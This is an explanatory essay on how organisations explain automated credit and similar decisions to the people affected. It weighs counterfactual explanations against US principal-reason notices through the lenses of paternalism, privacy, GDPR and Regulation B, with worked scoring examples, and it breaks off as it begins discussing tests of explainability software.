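# Paternalism, privacy and autonomy in explaining automated decisions to the people they affect

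## What people are told about automated decisions, and why something is always left out

An automated decision is one that an organisation makes about a person by running data through software, without anyone seriously weighing the result. For example, a scoring model refuses a loan within minutes, or fraud software shuts a driver out of a ride-hailing app. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) presents similar cases as typical. US credit law and EU data protection law both require organisations to tell people something about how they made such decisions. The decision maker (the organisation that uses the software and has to explain the result) nearly always gives some facts and leaves out others. The decision subject (the person the decision is about) then has to plan, complain or give up based on that selection.

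### From features to a refusal

The software behind such a decision uses a model, which is a formula, sometimes a very large one, that takes in facts about a person and returns a number. The facts, such as income or years in a job, are called features, and the number is called a score. In lending, a computer usually works out the formula from the records of past borrowers, so that a higher score indicates a better chance of repayment. The lender then sets a threshold and gives loans only to applicants who score at or above it.

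Take a lender with a very small model:

score = income in thousands of dollars + 2 × years in current job

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant earns $50,000 a year and has spent 3 years in her job. She scores 50 + 6 = 56, so the lender refuses her.

She is four points short of 60. She could gain them with another $4,000 of income, or with two more years in the job, at two points a year. A raise of $2,000 and one more year would also be enough. In general, a raise of *r* thousand dollars and *t* more years is enough whenever *r* + 2*t* is at least 4. The example is similar to, but simpler than, one in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019), which argues that explaining a decision only in part can give the explainer new power.

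This lender could print its whole rule on the refusal letter, since it takes up one line. But a real lender may use a model learned from data, which can have a very large number of features. Barocas and colleagues point out that an explanation suggesting a change to each of them would overwhelm the reader. So decision makers give partial explanations, mostly of two kinds, which name some features and leave out the rest of the model.

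US credit law requires lenders to send the people they turn down a short list of the main factors behind the refusal, known as the principal reasons. An applicant's letter might read "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" or "length of employment", both of which come from the sample form attached to the US rules. She cannot work out from either phrase how far she fell short, and if the reason is length of employment, she cannot even tell whether three years was too few or too many.

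A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change, such as "had you earned $4,000 more, we would have approved the loan." Computer scientists usually produce one by starting from the applicant's own features and searching for the nearest set of values at which the model's output changes from no to yes. Measuring distance requires comparing dollars with years, and there is no natural way to do that, so someone has to decide how large a raise counts for as much as a year in a job. The applicant sees the result of the search but normally isn't told how the two were weighed.

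The two kinds of explanation can identify different factors, even for people with the same score. Suppose another lender uses the same rule but takes off 10 points for a past bankruptcy. A man who earns $60,000 and has 3 years in his job would score 66, but the deduction leaves him with 56. "Earn $4,000 more" is a correct counterfactual explanation for him, as it was for her, but it leaves out the bankruptcy, without which he would have had the loan. A letter that gave "bankruptcy" as the principal reason would tell him why he was refused, but not how to get his next application approved.

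### Five reasons for leaving something out

The lender with the one-line rule shows that length alone cannot explain every omission. Decision makers have five reasons for withholding part of a model, and these reasons benefit different people.

- A short explanation is easier to take in than a long one. This serves the decision subject, though it also saves the decision maker trouble.
- The model may be a trade secret, which EU law defines as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and whose holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it so. Withholding it serves the decision maker.
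- People who know the rule may game it, meaning that they change the features a model measures without changing what those features indicate. An applicant who persuades a friendly employer to backdate her start date gains points and is no likelier to repay. Secrecy against gaming serves the decision maker first, and perhaps honest borrowers too, if fewer bad loans keep rates down.
- An explanation can expose other people. "A man on your street with your salary and five years in his job got the loan" might be very helpful to the applicant, but it is information about him. Withholding it serves third parties.
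- The decision maker may believe that some true piece of information would discourage or mislead the recipient, and leave it out for her own good. This serves the decision subject, provided the decision maker has judged her interests correctly.

In practice, a lender may have several of these reasons at once. A lender that hides its formula from competitors can truthfully add that customers prefer short letters, and the applicant cannot tell which reason was decisive. Some reasons can be ruled out in a particular case. For the applicant with 56 points, brevity is not a good reason, and gaming is a serious worry only if the lender does not check payslips and start dates. Other people's privacy is not at stake, because neither the formula nor the threshold identifies anybody. That leaves commercial secrecy and the lender's view of what is good for her, which need very different justifications.

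### Autonomy and paternalism

Most arguments for explaining decisions start from autonomy, a person's control over her own life. Barocas and colleagues identify two conceptions of autonomy in these arguments. On the instrumental conception, information matters because it lets a person act. Once the applicant knows about the $4,000, she can ask for a raise, look for a better-paid job or work more hours. On the moral conception, she has a claim to the reasons because the decision is about her, whether or not she can act on them. Counterfactual explanations fit the instrumental conception, while principal reasons are closer to the moral one. Someone might want both kinds of explanation. Advice about his income would help the man with the bankruptcy, but he could still fairly complain if he never learned what had counted against him.

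Leaving things out for the recipient's own good raises the charge of paternalism. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, offers a definition with three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting Z when

1. Z, or its omission, interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X acts without Y's consent; and
3. X does so only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare, or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

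So omissions count as interference, and silence can too. Dworkin lists lying and "withholding information that the person has a right to have" among the clear cases. A standard example is a doctor who keeps a diagnosis from a patient.

Suppose the lender tells the applicant about the $4,000 but not the two years, because its staff think waiting is poor advice for someone who needs money soon. The motive is her welfare, and she has not consented, since she does not know that anything was left out. It is harder to settle whether the omission interferes with her autonomy. On Dworkin's list, it clearly does if she had a right to the information. If she had no such right, the lender may have been merely unhelpful. Dworkin accepts that a definition that depends on whether someone has a right is not purely descriptive. A legal duty to explain can therefore turn an omission that would have been merely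 unhelpful into an interference.

The word "only" in the third condition is also a problem. If a lender leaves out the two-year route partly for the applicant's sake and partly to hide its formula, the strict definition does not count this as paternalism, even though she is just as badly informed as if the lender had acted only for her sake. Dworkin asks whether the condition is too strong. It probably is for companies, because they seldom act from a single motive. A looser definition suits them better, in which paternalism means overriding or bypassing a person's judgment for that person's good, even if the organisation also benefits.

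How objectionable this is depends partly on what the decision maker presumes to know. Dworkin distinguishes weak paternalism, which interferes with the means people choose only when those means are likely to defeat their own ends, from strong paternalism, which interferes because their ends seem mistaken. A lender that drops the two-year route because the applicant wrote on her form that she needs the loan by spring is at most a weak paternalist. A lender that drops it because it thinks people on her salary should not borrow is a strong paternalist, because it replaces her view of a good life with its own.

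The lender can argue in its defence that somebody has to choose. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, whose "libertarian paternalism" Dworkin discusses, argue that any way of presenting options makes some of them more likely to be chosen than others. A cafeteria has to put some dish at eye level, and it may as well be a healthy one. Similarly, a lender with room for only one counterfactual explanation has to pick a route to print, and whichever it picks will presumably attract more people. This answers the complaint that the lender chose at all. It is a much weaker defence if the lender had room to print both routes, and it gives no assurance that the lender chose with the applicant in mind.

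### Privacy as appropriate flow

To choose well on the applicant's behalf, a lender will want to know more about her, such as whether she is ill, has a child to look after, or plans to go back to college. Whether it is acceptable for the lender to have these facts is a question about privacy, and simply dividing information into public and private does not answer it well. The applicant has told many people about her health without agreeing that the lender should know.

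The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, called contextual integrity, fits this kind of case. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) ties the protection of privacy to the norms of particular settings, so that information must be both gathered and passed on in ways that suit the setting. In an example from Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, many people would not mind their doctor sharing their health records with another doctor but would object if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company. The information is the same, but the recipient and the terms on which it moves are different. Nissenbaum therefore describes privacy, in a passage the same text quotes, as "a right to appropriate flow of personal information" and not a right to secrecy or to control.

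In *Interactive Glossary*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider recommend applying the account by identifying the social context, describing the flow of information, finding the norms that apply to it and comparing the flow with those norms. When the applicant gives a lender her payslips to be assessed for a loan, the flow matches what people expect of lending. If her employer gave the lender her sick-leave record to help it judge whether to advise her to work longer hours, the flow would break the norms of employment, even if the purpose was kind. The comparison also applies to the man down the street, who told the lender his salary to get a loan, not to have it used as an example in someone else's letter.

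Nissenbaum (2007) presents contextual integrity as a framework for evaluating flows of information rather than a full definition of privacy. The framework is clearly difficult to apply to new practices. Tailored explanations of automated decisions are recent enough that settled norms for them may not exist, and a lender could argue that an applicant who wants good advice should expect to answer some questions.

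### What EU law provides

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with automated decisions mainly in two articles, both reprinted in the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a credit score. Article 15(1)(h) gives people the right to learn from an organisation that processes their data whether it makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. At least in those cases, they also have the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to be told the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for them. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law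 authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 also restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as health data, in these decisions. Neither provision uses the word "explanation", but recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding preamble, includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the suitable safeguards. The recital also gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision the rule covers.

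If the applicant had applied online in the EU, and no person had looked at her 56 points before the refusal went out, she could have invoked both articles. It is less certain what she would have received, because the GDPR recognises several of the reasons for leaving things out and leaves a good deal of room in deciding how much to disclose. Article 12 requires information to be concise and intelligible. Under Recital 63, access to one's data should not adversely affect the rights of others, including trade secrets, but the result should not be "a refusal to provide all information".

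The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, the Commission wants to abandon the general ban on solely automated decisions and make such decisions easier. Member states' governments seemed less keen. In March 2026 *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, noted that an early compromise text appeared to have dropped the changes to the article's structure. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027.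 The United Kingdom, which kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already replaced the article. Rijo writes that since 5 February 2026 British law has permitted significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, except those that involve specially protected data.

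## The argument that explanations both restore and shift power

A lender that can refuse a loan has power over the people who apply, and supporters of a duty to explain hope that explanations will give some of that power back. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, is one of several writers who base the case for explanation on autonomy. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* summarises the view of Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano, who connect autonomy with long-term planning. An unexplained refusal can upset plans that run for years. An applicant who knows how to reverse the refusal can go on making plans, because she has recourse, the ability to change a model's decision by acting on things within her control.

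Barocas and colleagues share the aim but doubt that partial explanations can achieve it without taking something back. Their argument has four steps.

1. Decision makers have a great deal of power over decision subjects, and explanations exist to return some of it.
2. An explanation that people can use has to leave out most of the model.
3. What is worth telling someone depends on what she can change, what the change would cost her and how it would affect the rest of her life. The decision maker does not know these things.
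4. The decision maker therefore has to choose what to tell her, either by guessing about her life or by finding out more about it.

Three tensions follow, which the paper calls unavoidable. A decision maker that wants to be helpful has to be both paternalistic and intrusive. Choosing what to tell people gives the decision maker a new power. Telling them much more would reduce the need to choose, but it would expose a model that the decision maker wants to keep hidden.

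### How true advice can fail

Suppose the applicant's lender scores her by adding her income in thousands of dollars to twice her years in her job, and requires a score of 60. It tells her only that it would have approved the loan if she had earned $4,000 more. She takes a new job that pays $55,000, $1,000 more than the lender had said she needed, and applies again. But her years in the job have gone back to 0, so she now scores 55, and the lender refuses her again.

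| What she does | Income | Years in job | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies today | $50,000 | 3 | 56 | Refused |
| Moves to a job at $55,000 | $55,000 | 0 | 55 | Refused |
| Waits a year and gets a $2,000 raise | $52,000 | 4 | 60 | Approved |
| Waits two years with no raise | $50,000 | 5 | 60 | Approved |
| Moves to a job at $60,000 | $60,000 | 0 | 60 | Approved |

Following the advice lowered her score by a point. At her new salary she will need two and a half years in the job to reach 60, six months longer than if she had stayed in her old job without a raise. The new job would have had to pay $10,000 more than the old one for her to reach 60 at once, because leaving the old job took six points off her score.

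The lender's statement was true. An applicant earning $54,000 with 3 years in her job scores 60, so a $4,000 raise from her current employer would have been enough. Barocas and colleagues, who use the same two features and a similar choice between a new job and a raise, trace the problem to a hidden assumption that everything else stays the same while one feature changes. Real actions often change several features at once. To be safe, the lender would also have had to tell her what not to change, and she did not know that her years in the job counted.

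### What the lender would have to know

With only two features, one more sentence in the letter would have prevented this mistake. With hundreds, the lender cannot warn her about everything, so it has to work out what she is likely to do and what would suit her. For that it would need to know a good deal about her life:

- **Her health.** If she is ill, working longer hours may be impossible. She may also want a new job for its health insurance, and advice to stay put for the sake of a loan would then be bad advice.
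- **Her family.** A new baby or an ageing parent may limit the hours she can work and the jobs she can take.
- **Her plans.** If she means to go back to college next year, both her income and her years in the job will probably fall, and she might do best to borrow before then or not at all.
- **Her prospects at work.** A raise that is due anyway costs her nothing. If it would take months of gruelling work, she may prefer to wait.
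- **Her deadline.** Waiting two years is useless to someone who needs the money by spring.

Even complete information would not settle the matter, because somebody has to weigh better insurance against a loan. A passage in Econlib's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5* argues more generally that nobody can judge whether information is desirable for steering a person without some idea of how that person should behave, all things considered. The lender would need to know the facts of her life and also have a view of how it ought to go.

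Barocas and colleagues call the possibility that lenders could collect such facts, for example by mining social media, "a privacy disaster". They draw on Nissenbaum's contextual integrity to explain why. The applicant told her friends about her pregnancy or her college plans under the norms of friendship, which do not include passing the news to a bank. The damage would also extend beyond her case. If creditors can see people's friendships, they may start to use them in credit decisions. People would then have a reason to hide or rearrange their friendships to get better credit, which would harm friendship itself for the sake of lending.

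The paper calls this an autonomy paradox because it treats privacy as a fundamental part of autonomy, and the lender can help the applicant run her life only by learning things that she has good reason to keep from it. "Paradox" is a little strong. The applicant gains some control over her finances and loses some control over who knows what about her, and the gain can sometimes be larger than the loss. The paper accepts this, giving the example of someone who sees the complete model, finds it overwhelming and would rather have tailored advice, even if that means disclosing what the decision maker needs to tailor it. It concludes that a better-informed explanation can still enhance autonomy "on balance".

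### The power to choose what people hear

The choice of what to tell people would matter even if the lender already knew everything about them. According to Barocas and colleagues, neither the law nor the technical proposals settle which factors an explanation may include, how hard each change would be for a person to make or how one change affects another. The decision maker is free to settle these and other questions, such as which interest rate the advice should aim for. At best the result is well-meant paternalism, and at worst the decision maker serves itself. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* already proposes combining explanations with automated advertising.

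Pamuk, who writes about governments rather than lenders, describes this as a trade between two kinds of power. A correct counterfactual explanation gives a person more power to get what she wants, but it also gives the explainer power over her, in the standard sense that the explainer can change what she does. She sees too little of the model to check the advice, so she has to take it on authority. Pamuk imagines a child protection agency that uses software to tell parents what they must change to keep their child. The advice might be to turn up on time for appointments, give up alcohol or move house. Nobody would force the parents to comply, but with so much at stake they would have little real choice.

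Better advice would not remove every limit on the power that explanations return. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) observes that work on recourse usually begins after someone has set the target, such as credit or admission. The applicant learns how to reach 60, but not why the lender requires 60 or why a year in a job should count as much as $2,000. Pamuk similarly complains that counterfactual explanations locate the problem in the individual, and wants officials to justify the system as a whole.

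Decision makers could tell people more, for example by offering several routes or a tool for trying out changes. This leaves the choice to the person who knows her own life best, and Barocas and colleagues think such approaches may be the most promising. But every extra answer reveals something about the model. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that either $4,000 more or two more years would have been enough. If she knows that the rule simply adds up these two features with fixed weights, she can work out the whole rule. Two years count as much as $4,000, so one year counts as much as $2,000. Since $54,000 with 3 years just passes, the rule approves anyone whose income in thousands of dollars plus twice the years is at least 60. Reconstructing a larger model would take many more answers, but Barocas and colleagues expect firms that worry about trade secrets and gaming to limit how freely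 people can explore.

### Whether selecting information is paternalism

Calling the lender paternalistic may seem odd, because it did not force the applicant to change jobs and may have printed one route just to keep the letter short.

An explanation may be paternalistic even if it involves no force. Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, rejects the idea that coercion is what makes paternalism objectionable, because a more coercive act can be less objectionable. Cholbi, in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, defends a version of the view that paternalists go wrong by substituting their own judgment about a person's ends or means for hers. A letter can do this as well as a threat can. *Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism broadly enough to include interference with someone's decision-making that is indifferent to her values. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion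 as Paternalism*, argues that even offering someone reasons can count as paternalism if it comes from distrust of her agency, conveys that distrust and intrudes on matters that are hers to decide.

The lender's motive is a better defence, but its strength depends on how the lender came to print the $4,000 figure. If its staff thought a higher income would be good for the applicant, they acted paternalistically on almost any definition. If a program returned the nearest point at which the model would approve the loan, nobody judged what would be good for her, so "paternalism" is the wrong word. Pamuk's objection to this kind of technical choice is that nobody gave the applicant's interests due consideration.

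Shortening an explanation is an intermediate case. A lender that shortens its letter to save itself trouble is not acting for the recipient's good, but one that shortens it to help her understand comes close to what Bondy (2024) calls epistemic paternalism, roughly interfering in other people's inquiry for their own epistemic benefit. This seems harmless if she can easily ask for the rest, but less so if she does not know that anything was left out.

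The 2020 paper claims only that decision makers must be paternalistic to produce *genuinely helpful* explanations, which is narrower than its summary, "paternalism in the name of autonomy", suggests. A lender that runs a distance calculation and posts the result avoids paternalism, but only because it is not trying to help.

The applicant may still have a valid complaint when the charge of paternalism fails. On Tsai's account, persuasion is objectionable only if it conveys distrust, and a silent omission conveys nothing. Yet silence leaves her worse placed than open condescension would, because she could argue with condescension. Harter (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, replies to Tsai that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. That account fits an applicant who would have wanted to hear about both routes.

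While discussing hidden nudges in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin mentions a test that fits the applicant's case even better. Under this test, an influence limits a person's autonomy if it shapes her choice, but she would reject it and it would stop working if she knew about it. If the applicant had known that the lender's letter left out her years in the job, she would presumably not have relied on it in deciding to resign. The test applies whether the lender meant well, wanted a short letter or never thought about her at all.

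### Consent and the comparison with a lawyer

People often hand over private information and let someone else decide what they need to hear. Barocas and colleagues give the example of hiring a lawyer. The client reveals very private facts, leaves important decisions to the lawyer and often gets answers she cannot understand. Hardly anyone would say she has lost autonomy by doing so. If the applicant agreed to a similar arrangement with her lender, the paradox might seem to disappear.

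Consent removes the paternalism, because Dworkin's definition requires that the person has not consented. He adds that any sensible view has to distinguish good done to people at their request from good "thrust upon them against their will". Consent could also make the flow of information more acceptable. An applicant who tells the lender about her illness because she wants advice is in a different position from one whose illness the lender discovered online.

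But she would still be dealing with a lender. The paper points out that lawyers owe their clients fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act in another person's interest, but lenders owe applicants no such duties. It suggests exploring them for people who explain decisions. A lawyer who learns that a client is ill may not use the fact against her, but a lender that learns this while giving advice might take it into account when she next applies, unless a rule prevents it. The client also chose her lawyer and can dismiss him, whereas the applicant gets her explanation from the organisation that has just refused her.

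A loan applicant's consent may not mean much if giving it is the only way to find out how to get the loan. Pamuk borrows the phrase "empowering subjection" from the political theorist Arash Abizadeh, who argues that people can gain real power by submitting to someone else. Pamuk accepts this but insists that such people are still subjects. Consent can therefore answer the charge of paternalism without reducing the lender's power. Barocas and colleagues reach a similar view. They call the tension difficult to resolve and suggest that resolving it may depend less on the quality of the explanation than on how powerful the decision maker is and what constrains it.

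### An experiment with advice that does not fit

A lender could give less specific advice and leave the planning to the applicant, instead of learning more about her. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos tested this idea in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025), explicitly in response to the 2020 paper. Participants acted as career counsellors for fictional students whom an employer had rejected for an internship. They read the rejection letter and chose courses to help the student reapply successfully as soon as possible. The algorithm behind the letter had no information about the course timetable, much as a lender has none about an applicant's family.

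Some letters contained a counterfactual explanation, an example of a skill profile that the employer would have accepted. Others contained "reason codes", a ranked list of the three most important skills, like the principal reasons in a credit notice. The 100 participants in the analysis each saw both kinds of letter and got their students accepted about equally often, 78.5% of the time with counterfactuals and 77.2% with reason codes.

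The difference was in how long the successful students took, which could only be between two and three semesters. When the timetable suited the counterfactual advice, they needed an average of 2.00 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.08 with reason codes. When it did not, they needed 2.90 with counterfactuals and 2.47 with reason codes. A two-semester route existed in those cases too, but most participants given a precise recommendation followed it closely and missed the faster route.

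Even so, 74% of participants preferred the counterfactuals, often because they were more specific. One of the minority wrote that the list "feels more like advice" and left more of a choice. The majority's preference weakens the hope that consent will solve the problem, since people may well choose the kind of explanation that serves them worse.

A further experiment compared reason codes with two counterfactuals shown side by side. Acceptance was 88.1% with the two counterfactuals and 72.3% with reason codes. When one of the two routes suited the timetable, acceptance was also faster with the counterfactuals, at 2.13 semesters against 2.34. When neither did, it was much slower, at 2.95 against 2.36. Offering a choice of routes clearly helps, but mainly if the explainer happens to include a good one.

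These results support the claim that precise advice works poorly when the explainer does not know a person's circumstances. They are weaker evidence for sending people vague lists, because the participants were planning for imaginary students and knew that each listed skill needed improving, whereas a credit notice often leaves unclear whether a listed factor needs improving. Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, argue that the lists of important features many companies send to comply with consumer protection rules can undermine consumers.

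*Explanation Hacking* (2024) rejects the focus on feasible advice and proposes that explanations should aim at understanding instead. If the applicant had understood how the lender weighed her years in the job, she could have worked out for herself how much leaving would hurt her application. But the lender would have had to reveal more of its model to give her that understanding.

### Offering the whole model on request

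The paper defends partial explanations largely by appealing to the reader's limits. It says that an explanation cannot be complete "for her own sake", because a large model would overwhelm her. This is a good reason not to put the whole model in every letter, but a poor reason to refuse it to a person who asks, since she can stop reading whenever she likes. The lender could send a short letter and offer the full model on request. That would leave only the other reasons for secrecy, such as trade secrets and gaming, most of which primarily protect the lender.

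It is less clear how much the offer would help her. It would solve her problem completely if the system used the two-feature rule, but she would need somebody to interpret a model with thousands of parameters. Pamuk argues that full transparency gives ordinary people too much technical detail and too little help in making sense of it. Experts then have to select and translate the information, and in government they often come from the companies that built the system. They gain power over the public and over officials who do not understand their own software.

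This is a serious objection to relying on disclosure alone, though it is probably weaker in lending. An applicant with access to the full model could take it to a consumer organisation or a debt adviser. That adviser would also select what to tell her and need to know about her life. But she could choose the adviser, who would not be the lender that had refused her, so the arrangement would be much closer to hiring a lawyer.

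### Whether the tensions are unavoidable

When the lender can print its whole rule on one line, it does not have to select what to tell the applicant or know anything about her health or family. She can compare the new job with the raise herself. The first two tensions therefore depend on the lender choosing to keep its model secret or using one too large to explain in full, which may also be a choice.

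Lenders could reply that complex models predict better, and that giving them up would mean more bad loans and more wrongful refusals. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, notes that empirical studies have not found a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. If a simple model would do nearly as well for a particular kind of loan, a lender that uses a complex one has itself created the need for selection. Barocas and colleagues partly anticipate this point when they list, among the attractions of partial explanations, that developers no longer have to limit the complexity of their models. But the absence of a clear trade-off in general does not show that a simple model will match a complex one in every case, and even a model that a statistician can understand may be too long to explain in a letter. "Unavoidable" is too strong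 for lending as a whole, but it may well be right for a lender whose complex model is more accurate.

Buijsman proposes another solution, in which people make the decisions and an opaque system only supports them, so that the decision-makers can explain the result without referring to the system. Their explanations would still be selective, because people leave things out too. Pamuk accepts that human officials have much the same power over people when they tell them how to reverse a decision, but considers the automated case worse, partly because people lose the chance to speak up for themselves. A loan officer who advised the applicant to earn $4,000 more would also have been choosing what to tell her, but she could have asked him whether it mattered if the money came from a new job.

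## The short list of reasons given to refused borrowers in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit for about fifty years, whether a loan officer or a computer made the decision. The law requires them to report what counted against an applicant, not to advise her what to do next. A lender can do this using only its own scoring system, so it doesn't need to find out about her health, family or plans. This seems to avoid the conflict between being helpful and being intrusive. But a lender with a large model still has to decide which factors counted most, and the rules allow more than one way to do so.

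### What Congress wanted in 1976

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) began in 1974 as a ban on discrimination by sex and marital status. In 1976, Congress added the other prohibited grounds, such as race, religion and age (Federal Reserve Board, 1999). It also required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that now oversees these rules, summarised the purposes of the duty in a guidance document, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). One was to prevent discrimination. A Senate report called the duty "a strong and necessary adjunct to the antidiscrimination purpose of the legislation", and federal appeals courts later reasoned that lenders who know they must explain a decision will be less inclined to discriminate.

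The other purpose was to educate applicants. In a passage that Barocas and colleagues quote, the senators expected refused applicants to learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". Their examples of deficiencies were a short time living in the area, a recent change of job and too much existing debt. Applicants could then improve their credit, or correct the lender if it had relied on wrong information.

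These purposes sometimes require different reasons. For the man who lost 10 points because of a past bankruptcy, a letter that names the bankruptcy records the lender's real reason, which a court looking for discrimination would need. But he can't act on that reason unless the bankruptcy belonged to someone else with the same name and he can have the mistake corrected.

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), covers credit reports, the files that specialised companies keep on people's borrowing. A lender that relied on outside information must say so. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the person's credit.

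### What a notice has to contain

Regulation B contains the detailed rules under ECOA. The Federal Reserve Board wrote it, and the CFPB took it over in July 2011. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it can give its reasons at once or, as the Federal Reserve Board (2011) explains, tell her that she has a right to them. Lawyers call the refusal letter an adverse action notice. Adverse action also includes closing an account, worsening its terms or refusing to raise a credit limit.

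Regulation B requires the reasons to be specific. A lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score, so "you scored 56 and needed 60" would not be enough.

The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* gives further detail. Lenders have a strong motive to follow it, because doing so in good faith protects them from civil liability. Four of its points determine most of what a borrower learns.

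- The regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, but the commentary describes more than four as "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". Together with the similar limit in the FCRA, this explains why notices usually list about four.
- A lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal.
- It must name the real factor even if the connection with repayment is obscure. The commentary's example is "age of automobile".
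- It need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

Regulators set the limit of about four reasons by judging, once for all borrowers, what helps readers. This is paternalistic, but only mildly, because a lender may list more and the regulators were probably right that few people want forty reasons. But the limit also lets a lender safely stop at four, however many features its model uses.

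By contrast, the ban on leaving out a principal reason means that a lender may not conceal the bankruptcy to spare the man's feelings, or the applicant's years in her job because it thinks waiting is bad advice. It also may not conceal them to protect its formula. As written, the rule firmly prohibits choosing reasons to benefit the borrower or the lender, but its effect depends on how the lender decides which reasons are principal.

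Letting lenders omit the direction is harder to defend. An applicant can probably guess it for "length of employment", but "age of automobile" is harder. An old car might count against her because it is worth little as security, or a new one because the payments are high. In some machine-learning models, a feature can raise the score up to a point and then lower it, so even an expert could not guess the direction from the name alone. The phrase "length of employment" also would not reveal a typing error that had turned her three years into three months. Adding "too short" would take only a couple of words and disclose very little about the model.

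A borrower may also receive two lists, an FCRA list of what lowered her credit score and an ECOA list of the reasons this lender refused her. Under the commentary, the first cannot substitute for the second. If the lender also considered her income and years in her job, the lists may have little in common, and she has to work out which one to act on.

### Two permitted methods and two different answers

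To find the principal reasons in a scoring system, a lender needs something to compare the applicant with. The commentary suggests two methods, which Barocas and colleagues trace back to 1985. The lender can compare her points on each factor with the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. In both cases, the principal reasons are the factors on which she falls furthest below the average.

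The applicant in the running example has 50 points for income and 6 for her years in the job, and she needs a total of 60 to pass. Suppose that applicants who just pass earn an average of $48,000 and have been in their jobs for an average of six years, while the averages for all applicants are $58,000 and five years.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just pass | Difference | Average of all applicants | Difference |
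|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 | 48 | +2 | 58 | −8 |
| Years in job | 6 | 12 | −6 | 10 | −4 |
| Total | 56 | 60 | −4 | 68 | −12 |

If the lender compares the applicant with people who barely pass, her income is slightly higher than theirs and she falls short only on years in the job, so her letter would give length of employment as the reason. If the lender compares her with all applicants, she falls short on both, but by twice as much on income, so income becomes the main reason. The lender may use either method, and these parts of the commentary don't require it to tell her which one it chose.

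The choice of method could affect what she does. If her letter mentions only length of employment, she has a reason to stay in her current job. If it puts income first, she may take the new job at $55,000, which would lower her score to 55. With only two factors, a lender that listed both would at least alert her to the second. But in a model with hundreds of factors, a factor that ranks third under one method might rank tenth under the other and be left out of the letter.

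Barocas and colleagues object that neither method compares the applicant with the decision boundary, the line between approval and refusal. The objection holds for the second method but is slightly overstated for the first. When a score is a sum of points, the differences on each factor add up to the difference between the totals. The average total of those who just pass is at least 60, and a refused applicant's total is below 60, so she must score below their average on at least one factor. In this example the differences add up to −4, and she was 4 points short of approval.

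The second method offers no such guarantee. If a lender refuses most people, its average applicant might score 45 for income and 5 for years in the job. Our applicant would be above average on both and still be refused, and the method would produce no reason. It compares her with a typical applicant, which doesn't explain why the lender turned her down. Regulators could narrow lenders' choice by dropping this method, without requiring lenders to disclose anything more about their models.

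The choice of method matters less when one factor dominates. The man with the bankruptcy gets 60 points for income and 6 for his years in the job, and loses 10 for the bankruptcy. If nobody in the comparison groups has been bankrupt, he is 10 points short on that factor and at most 6 short on any other, so both methods put the bankruptcy first. The methods rank the factors differently for people like the applicant, who have moderate shortfalls on several of them.

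Barocas and colleagues add that it is unclear whether lenders use either method. The commentary also accepts any other method that gives results substantially similar to those of either one. This permission is broad because the two methods can give different results.

### Testing the software that finds the reasons

Both methods assume that each factor earns a separate number of points. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of features in ways that cannot be neatly separated. When it does, lenders use additional software to estimate how much each feature contributed to a refusal. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested such tools for FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, with researchers at Stanford. JPMorgan Chase, a large lender, was among the project's funders.

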